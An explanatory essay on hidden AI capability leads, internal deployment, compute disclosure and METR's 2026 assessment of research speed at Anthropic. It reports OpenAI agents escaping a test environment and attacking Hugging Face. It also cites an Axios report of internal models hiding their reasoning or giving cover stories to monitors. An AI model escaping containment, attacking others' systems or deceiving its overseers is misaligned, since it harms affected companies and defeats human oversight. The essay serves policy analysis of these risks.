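# Shared capability evaluation and compute transparency as safeguards against a hidden AI lead

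## What a hidden AI lead is and why openness is proposed against it

A hidden lead is an advantage in AI capability that the leader's rivals, government or public do not know about. Small hidden leads are common because developers finish new models, and often start using them, before announcing them. The worry is that a company or state might build AI far stronger than anyone else's and keep it secret until nobody could respond. One proposed safeguard is openness, which would let outsiders test every leading developer's strongest models and know how much computing power each developer has.

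In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme kind of AI lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 chapter summary for an online reading group, defines this as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Its holder could overcome all opposition, whether or not it ever tried. Bostrom argued that if progress accelerates steeply, a project that starts only slightly later than the leader can still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He also thought that authorities could easily monitor a very large project but might struggle to trace a small one designed from the start to be secret.

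Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI models. The compute used to train a model is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Compute transparency means disclosing how much compute a developer has and what the developer uses it for. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as finding a flaw in software, as opposed to how it tends to behave. In a shared evaluation, testers run the same capability tests on several developers' strongest models, and more than one party sees the results.

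"Strongest" has to include models that the public has never seen. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. They found only limited public evidence of how common this is. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

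### Who hides, and from whom

A company might hide its lead from competitors and the public for commercial reasons. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour, and Stix and colleagues argue that a system able to do their work could be worth more kept inside the company than sold. Selling access would also help competitors catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, adds fear as a motive in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects the leaders of a secret AGI project to fear public backlash, rivals racing harder, and being shut down.

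That last fear could also lead a company to hide the project from its own government. Kokotajlo doubts that the company would hide it from everyone in government. If an employee blew the whistle and the President had known nothing, the White House might well stop the project, but a President the company had already briefed would be inclined to see the whistleblower as a traitor. So it is more likely that a few people in the executive branch would know and the legislature would not. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, is a rough precedent. Its leaders worked to keep it from Congress, partly because they feared that Congress would cut off the money.

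A state hiding an AI lead from other states is a different problem, because no higher authority can make it report. A government can order a company on its territory to disclose its compute and test results, but it can only ask another state to do so. It then needs verification, which means checking the other state's claims by methods that do not depend on trusting that state. A project can also stay secret from one group after another has discovered it, as when Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress remained unaware of it.

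### The argument for openness

Nobody among these writers sets the case out as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A lead becomes decisive only if others fail to respond in time.
2. Secrecy buys the leader that time.
3. Building frontier AI takes large physical inputs, such as chips, buildings and electricity, and outsiders can count these.
4. Outsiders can also test what comes out.
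5. So disclosing the inputs and the results takes the time away.

Compute transparency relies on the inputs to AI development being large and countable. It can show who is able to build a very strong model before that model exists, but not what anyone has already built. Capability evaluation relies on testing the models themselves, so it can show how strong a given model is but does not help with one the developer conceals. Each method partly makes up for the other's limits. A large block of compute with no known model to account for it is a reason to ask questions, and an unexpectedly strong test result can reveal a jump in capability that was not apparent from the compute figures.

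Such a jump may be the most important case. Stix and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster, that runs almost entirely on better software. The company buys no unusual quantity of chips, so anyone watching its purchases and construction would miss the change. A figure for total compute wouldn't reveal it either. A breakdown by use might, since compute would presumably move from serving customers to running research, but the breakdown has to come from the company or from somebody with access to its records. Testing could also fall short. As the paper points out, people can only report what they can measure, and very fast progress could exhaust the existing tests before anyone had written harder ones.

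Even perfect disclosure is a safeguard only if others respond to it. Learning that it is seven months behind does not close the gap for a rival, but it does give the rival a chance to put more effort into catching up or to press for a law. A state could also bargain or turn to deterrence and export controls, which are strategies in their own right. The chance to respond may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on whether the rival has any means of acting on it.

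Some advocates deliberately separate openness about results from openness about methods. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that a developer tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan, without saying how it achieved it. They were also willing to let the US government's AI Safety Institute make the announcement without naming the company. That protects trade secrets, but rivals would know that a lead existed without knowing whose it was, which is a drawback if the purpose is to let them respond.

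### How quickly a hidden lead can grow

Some arithmetic shows why a few months of secrecy might matter. Measure progress in months at the ordinary pace, so that one unit is whatever the field normally achieves in a month. Suppose the leader starts *L* months ahead. AI assistance multiplies the leader's research speed by *s*, while rivals carry on at a speed of 1. Each hidden month then adds *s* − 1 months to the gap, and after *t* hidden months the lead is

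*L* + (*s* − 1)*t*.

With a starting lead of three months, the results are these:

| Research speed of the leader | Lead after 1 hidden month | Lead after 6 hidden months |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 2 | 4 months | 9 months |
| *s* = 5 | 7 months | 27 months |

If the leader is moving at double speed, disclosure after one month instead of six means that rivals learn of the gap when it is four months instead of nine. At five times the ordinary speed, they learn of it at seven months instead of twenty-seven. The faster the leader moves, the further rivals fall behind during each month that disclosure is delayed. But disclosure alone does not narrow the gap. If rivals hear the news in the first month and cannot act on it, a leader moving at five times the ordinary speed will still be twenty-seven months ahead at the end of the sixth.

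How serious a twenty-seven-month lead is depends on whether the rivals can speed up. At their ordinary pace, they need twenty-seven months to reach the leader's current position. If they acquire equally good AI assistance, they need about 5.4 months (27/5). If they had learned of the leader's progress after one month and matched its speed immediately, they would have been about six weeks behind.

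Stix and colleagues make a similar calculation. They assume that algorithmic efficiency ordinarily triples each year, so a developer can reach the same performance a year later with a third of the training compute. They then imagine an internally deployed system that raises the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. Because nine is three squared, a year of ordinary progress would take six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but making a year's progress in six months is a doubling, so the example belongs in the *s* = 2 row of the table.

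The formula holds *s* constant, although Stix and colleagues expect a company to keep replacing its research system with a better one, which would raise *s* month by month. Good ideas might also get harder to find, which would lower it. The formula also assumes that nothing leaks, and it does not show how many months would make a lead decisive. Kokotajlo guessed at this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) and a later review of it. He reasoned that a thirty-year technological lead was probably not enough for domination through much of human history, but probably was during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI brings change ten to a hundred times faster than that, 0.3 to 3 years might be enough.

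The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that rivals stay at a speed of 1, which is close to a mistake that Kokotajlo later acknowledged. The 2019 argument had treated a lead as likely to last or even lengthen. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that this confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If only a tenth of the leader's new ideas come from its own staff and the rest from discoveries open to everybody, those shared discoveries act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead measured in time shrinks sharply.

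The alarming figures in the table apply only if the leader's acceleration comes from something nobody else can use. AI coding tools that any company can buy speed everyone up, but a research system that the leader keeps to itself would widen the gap whether or not the public knew it existed. Publishing the system's test scores would warn rivals of what they faced but would not give them access to it.

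### What secrecy could do, and who should be told

Kokotajlo's 2025 essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guesses that the public already typically hears of a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first exists. This is an insider's estimate, not a measurement. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will try to lengthen this delay while they use the system to automate their own research.

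During that time, perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is superhuman systems that are misaligned, pursuing goals other than the intended ones, while the people in charge believe the systems are aligned. If the systems are trustworthy, the small group of executives and officials would hold unprecedented power and be strongly tempted to keep it.

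Stix and colleagues describe how that power might build up. A company with an AI workforce it can copy at will could outcompete ordinary firms in almost any sector. It might also acquire abilities that people associate with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the checks that constrain a democratic state. In the paper's darkest scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest system and use it against an elected government. They would need very few human conspirators, whereas a conventional coup needs many, any of whom may refuse or talk. Stix and colleagues present this scenario as hypothetical, but its mechanism requires no exotic assumption beyond the AI capability itself.

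Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make things worse, because announcing milestones would set off an intense race won by whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI most aggressively. The best hope seemed to be for responsible people to reach AGI first. Kokotajlo now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out what is going on even if the American public does not. If so, secrecy mainly keeps information from people who might exercise some oversight. Kokotajlo has also given up the hope placed in responsible people, because even they would be tempted to abuse the power.

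The essay recommends much less than full publication. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would stay secret. Once its systems passed an agreed score, a company would keep a public leaderboard of its best internal results. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. It would also publish its safety case, the argument for why its systems will not cause a catastrophe, and let employees criticise that case openly. Kokotajlo is unsure about the diagnosis and even less sure about these particular remedies, and accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner.

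In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that publicity might only move power from a company to a government. Once the government understood what the company had built, the reader argued, it would take it over, and the public would be no better off. This seems a fair objection to the idea that disclosure automatically disperses power, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that disclosure gives others a chance to respond.

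Apollo agrees that somebody outside the company must know, but would tell far fewer people. It wants companies to give selected government agencies details of an internal system's capabilities, test results and safeguards before they start using it. It favours giving the public minimal or high-level information, partly to avoid feeding a race. This is close to the view that Kokotajlo gave up, and the disagreement depends on whether rivals who learned of a lead would speed up or are already going as fast as they can. Apollo's arrangement deals well with a company that hides a lead from its government. But if a few senior officials are in on the secret, as Kokotajlo expects, a confidential report to the executive branch may go to the people who are hiding it.

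The general call for more transparency has wider support than either blueprint. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a growing coalition behind the call, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

### Are leads too short and leaky to matter?

Skeptics of a hidden AI lead can point out that technologies have historically spread. In a guest passage in Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with a better technology will normally do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and will usually make more money by selling or leasing the technology than by keeping it to itself. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely.

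Recent measurements of AI also suggest that leads are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gives average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. If open-weight models follow this closely, the leading companies are presumably even closer to one another.

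The doubt probably holds against the idea that one company could pull far ahead at today's pace. It is weaker against a hidden lead, partly because these figures date a capability from its public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Kokotajlo is right in guessing that private models are three to nine months ahead of public ones, a model three months behind the public frontier is six to twelve months behind the private one. The true gap is likely to be smaller, because the makers of open-weight models also have unreleased work.

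Christiano's figure is also out of date. A project with a larger budget needs a smaller jump, so by the same arithmetic a team with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold gain rather than a 10,000-fold one. The expectation that companies will sell what they build holds only while selling is more profitable than using the system to build the next one, and Stix and colleagues expect that to change.

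Leaks do not reach everyone. A spy's report helps the government that employs the spy, but not voters, legislators, or a smaller country without such spies. The likelihood of leaks is therefore a better reason to relax about one great power deceiving another than about a company deceiving the public. The table above began with a short lead of three months. Whether the gap stays near three months depends on how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones and how much they speed up research. Researchers have begun to measure both.

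## How far unreleased models have run ahead of public ones

Over seven months of 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average an estimated two to four months ahead of its best publicly available model. For other companies, the evidence is mostly individual cases in which outsiders learned of a capability because the developer chose to announce it or because something went wrong.

### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

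In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. It launched GPT-5 a few weeks later but did not release the experimental model. At the end of August, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) described that model's release as still months away. Because OpenAI chose to announce the result, the public knew about the capability long before anyone outside the company could try the model. But the public had only that one result and could not find out how the model performed at anything else.

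Most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in late February 2026, according to a chart in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic announced the model in April but gave access only to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's scores, puts the jump at about half a year of normal progress in two months.

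Anthropic disclosed all this voluntarily and in some detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company published benchmark results for a model it was not releasing. Anthropic also said that staff had used the model widely late in its development, with an average fourfold productivity gain. Still, most of the company had the model for at least a month before the announcement.

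The third case became public because of an attack. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of a model that was supposed to be working in a secure test environment. According to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), OpenAI's agents worked together over several months to break out, then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved and collaborated.

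The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes in a 2026 report that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. But OpenAI arguably had little choice, because the victim was another company. The public learned what the agents could do from a successful break-in. It is less clear when OpenAI's staff first understood it.

All three cases came to light, so they can't show how often a capability stays hidden. They do show that a capability can be hidden in several ways. The public may know that a model exists but be unable to test it, know its scores but have no access to it, or know nothing about it until it does some damage.

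### The gap in points and in months

*If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, November 2026) uses METR's chart of Anthropic's public and internal models to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points on the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. It rises to 5.4 if Claude Fable, a public model, is excluded on the days it was out of public use, when the best public model was a weaker one. The lowest average among Brinton's variants is 4.5.

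The index pools many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, and a point is a unit on that scale rather than a percentage. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic follows the method of Epoch AI's public index but adds results from its own internal benchmarks, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable.

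A gap of 5 points is about the difference between OpenAI's o1 and o3, successive reasoning models released four months apart, in December 2024 and April 2025. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), by the Japanese news site oaoage, lists o1 at 142.5 and o3 at 149 on Anthropic's index. On Epoch AI's index, the two models are 4.4 points apart.

Dividing the gap in points by the yearly rate of progress and multiplying by twelve gives the gap in months, so the answer depends heavily on the rate. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Anthropic has recently moved faster. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads a trend of about 29 points a year from METR's chart, in line with METR's own estimate that the company's pace has roughly doubled.

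| Anthropic's internal lead over its public models | Points | Months at 14 points a year | Months at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, late February to late September 2026 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| The same, counting Fable's absence | 5.4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Early December 2026 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The right-hand column shows roughly how long ago Anthropic reached the level of its current public models. The column beside it shows how long someone still moving at the older pace would need to cover the same distance, which is closer to what a rival would care about. This second estimate is rougher because the 14 points come from Epoch AI's index and the gaps from Anthropic's.

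The December figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) highlights two scores, 186.3 for an internal model and 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public one. A commenter there estimated a gap of three and a half months, assuming progress of two points a month. The commenter also noticed that Anthropic had elsewhere given the related Mythos 5.2 a score of 177.12, and suspected that the company had changed the weighting, so a difference of a point or two between documents may mean very little.

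The gap also varied a lot around the average. Two of the internal snapshots on METR's chart have the same date as a public model and beat it by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay converts to three weeks. On other days the gap must have been well above 5 points.

The calculation may understate what was hidden. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, which leaves out any earlier period when only a small team had it. An index of general ability can also rise modestly while one dangerous skill, such as hacking, improves sharply. But the margins of error are wide, and the calculation compares Anthropic's internal models with its own public ones, so it can't show whether Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI or Google, which had unreleased models of their own.

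### Models that may stay inside

The gap stays at a few months only if companies eventually release their internal models. In *AI employees sound alarm*, a November 2026 Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers had struggled to contain the models in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or produced a cover story for the humans monitoring them. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

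Mills's anonymous sources said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, a claim that is hard to check. By Anthropic's own figures ten days later, the gap between its unreleased and public models was about 7 points, somewhat more than the step from o1 to o3. That is a substantial difference, but hardly a different class of model. The sources may have been thinking of particular skills, and mathematics is a likely one, since Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

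OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made the same point almost two years earlier. Tests that developers run just before release come too late for a model that staff are already using or a thief could already steal.

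*Beware delaying public deployment*, written when Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for four months, argues that well-meant delays widen the gap between internal and public AI. It tentatively recommends against delaying release unless development slows too. The argument about the gap seems right, because a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one.

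*The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that the delay has some value as an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms could use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get one as good. This only works if someone outside the company has access, as the selected organisations did with Mythos Preview. The essay presents theft as the larger concern, because a foreign government that steals an internal model catches up immediately, whereas copying public models always leaves it months behind. The essay therefore recommends that companies tell the US government more about their best internal systems, and that the government help protect them.

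### What developers are asked to disclose

Charnock and colleagues have drawn up the most specific list. They count a model as internally deployed if it helps with AI research, produces training data, runs evaluations or maintains the developer's core systems, even if the public can use it too. This definition is broader than the one Stix and colleagues use. The breadth makes sense for safety, since a public model with access to a company's training systems can do harm there, but a hidden lead concerns only the models that outsiders lack.

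| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; differences from public models; share of internal computing that internal models receive | Outsiders can see the pace of progress and any sudden jump | Rivals learn the company's research strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to training systems that an expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how much harm an internal failure could do | Rivals learn valuable working methods; the company may face criticism |
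| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; stress tests of safeguards; scores on tests for misalignment | Experts can check the protections and find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn what to evade |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Outsiders can see who controls the models and whether anyone can object | Companies may avoid looking hard at themselves, or point to laxer rivals as an excuse |

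Researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that companies often have not applied safeguards to their internal models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risks by publishing summaries and giving details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. If a company is unwilling to answer everything, they name four priorities: which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models broadly differ from public ones, what safeguards apply, and how much of the training system's code a human expert reviews.

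IFP's report makes 23 recommendations about automated AI research, meaning the use of AI to improve AI. The first is that companies publish much more about it, including how their internal and public models compare on every measure, how they divide their compute between tasks, and how quickly their models are improving. IFP thinks the commercial and geopolitical objections are manageable because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the general science already, but it makes an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs.

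But IFP does not want the law to require any of this. Its second recommendation calls for legislation on risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. IFP therefore leaves disclosure of the figures that would show a lead most directly to companies' goodwill. Incident reports to the government would help after an accident like the Hugging Face attack, but a company whose powerful model behaved perfectly might have no incident to report. For Chinese developers, IFP relies on better intelligence collection.

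AI labs have voluntarily disclosed some information about their internal work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 counted three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, on Anthropic's December charts. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had included an unreleased November model on one of its own charts.

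### Which disclosures would reveal a lead

The most useful item is a comparison of internal and public models, with scores, which directly shows a company's lead over the public. Showing a lead over rivals would require a shared evaluation, because an index that includes one company's private benchmarks can't rank the others fairly. In their priority list, Charnock and colleagues ask only for a broad description of the difference between internal and public models, which might reveal a jump like Mythos Preview's but would probably miss a lead that grew steadily.

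Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, can be a misleading guide to capability. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged charts of it in late 2026, but Kaplan warns that it misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. oaoage notes that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A company could therefore publish an accurate loss curve and still have a large hidden lead. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two curves but not their levels.

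The compute used for a single training run is also a poor guide. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each, which 机器之心 described as lower than people usually assume. A breakdown of compute by use, the number of hours that models work unsupervised and the share of research they perform are more informative. These measures would suggest that a company was speeding up, possibly before its scores showed it, but not how far ahead it was.

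Information about safeguards and governance is almost no help in estimating the size of a lead. However, one part of governance, who has access to the strongest model, is relevant to the risk that a small group could abuse it.

At 29 points a year, a company gains about 7 points in 90 days, which is more than the average gap that Brinton found. A quarterly report could therefore arrive after a lead as large as the one in 2026 had opened up. Learning of such a lead earlier would depend mostly on the duty to report significant changes sooner, and the company itself decides what is significant.

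Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily check any of these reports, and that a developer could understate what its models do. They think the temptation is weak, because a false statement leaves a written record that regulators can use later. That is reasonable for ordinary safety claims but much less reassuring for a company with a very large lead, which has the most to gain from understating it and might expect to be beyond regulators' reach by the time anyone compared the record with the facts. Outside evaluators with access to the models would be a better check, although the public might still not learn what they find. When METR examined Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

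## METR's 2026 assessment of research speed inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is a good test of what an outside evaluator can learn from a leading developer and share with others. METR concluded that, as of October 2026, the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish that conclusion, but not most of the evidence behind it.

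### Access, money and independence

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed summary of the study. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

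*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access unprecedented. The team saw measures of both main stages of training, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys.

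*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR read test results that Anthropic had produced and asked the people who produced them what they meant, so this was not a capability evaluation. An evaluator working this way can catch a misleading interpretation, but would have more trouble catching a false record.

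Anthropic also dropped one planned part of the study midway, a check by METR of how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion when the check ended. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two weeks before the study finished, gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive facts that the company can't make public, and presents evaluators with deep access as the substitute. For compute transparency, the substitute failed in this case, since neither the public nor METR got a checked figure for the split.

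METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It does not seem to need Anthropic's money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

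### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

The public part of the estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. In the usual form of item response theory, the method behind the index, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

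An easy benchmark soon stops being useful because scores level off near 100%. With *a* set to 1, raising *C* − *D* from 0 to 1 lifts the expected score from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 5 to 6 lifts it only from 99.3% to 99.8%, a difference that noise could hide. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way.

The rate of progress is the slope of a line through the models' scores, plotted by date. The speed-up is the slope since October 2025 divided by the earlier slope. dprkay read the later slope from METR's chart as 29 points a year, so a speed-up of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

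| Basis of METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment, including evidence that Anthropic redacted | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise) |

The confidence interval in the first row understates the overall uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to fit. The second row comes from changing assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed across tasks. The speed-up is a ratio, so the size of a point doesn't affect it, but it does depend on whether a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as one at the bottom. Stretching the top of the scale makes the recent slope steeper. METR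 said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone is compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling.

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The main analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier figures, in which case the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison misleading.

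The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate in an Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes with a new model, was about 1.7, and that adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. METR's evidence counts against that explanation, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the points quite well.

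Most of METR's team settled on a figure of about 2 for "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade. It is uncertain how far the gains carry over to open-ended work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's numbers to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2<sup>0.8</sup> is about 1.74.

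One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

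The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a sceptical explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic perhaps got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. On Epoch AI's public index, the pace of the whole frontier roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That change reflected OpenAI's pace. Anthropic's showed no change at the time, but roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration on top of the first, one would expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as it originally did, but each company doubled its speed only once.

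Independent evidence supports the first half of this story. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past progress and tested how well each one predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is also compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation of how the speed-up began. The disagreement is about why the speed-up continued. The answer affects how worrying it is, because a company that adopted its rivals' methods late is catching up, while one whose private models speed up its research may be pulling ahead.

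Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Cotra takes the 80% roughly at face value and argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two.

The argument has three steps. First, capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms, so if overall progress doubles while compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if algorithms normally contribute one to two times as much as compute, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain. Second, finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the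 two are equally important and that compute is fixed, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Third, the easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times the labour.

Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The similarity to Cotra's 10 depends on the relative weights assumed for labour and compute. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, the second step would give roughly 3 to 5 times instead of 4 to 9.

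### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public learned that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but not which bottlenecks it had considered or why it had dismissed them.

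Anthropic said it had removed confidential details because they could help its competitors move faster. This is plausible, since a measurement of which methods are producing the gains is useful to competitors as well as evaluators. METR reported the company's rationale without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

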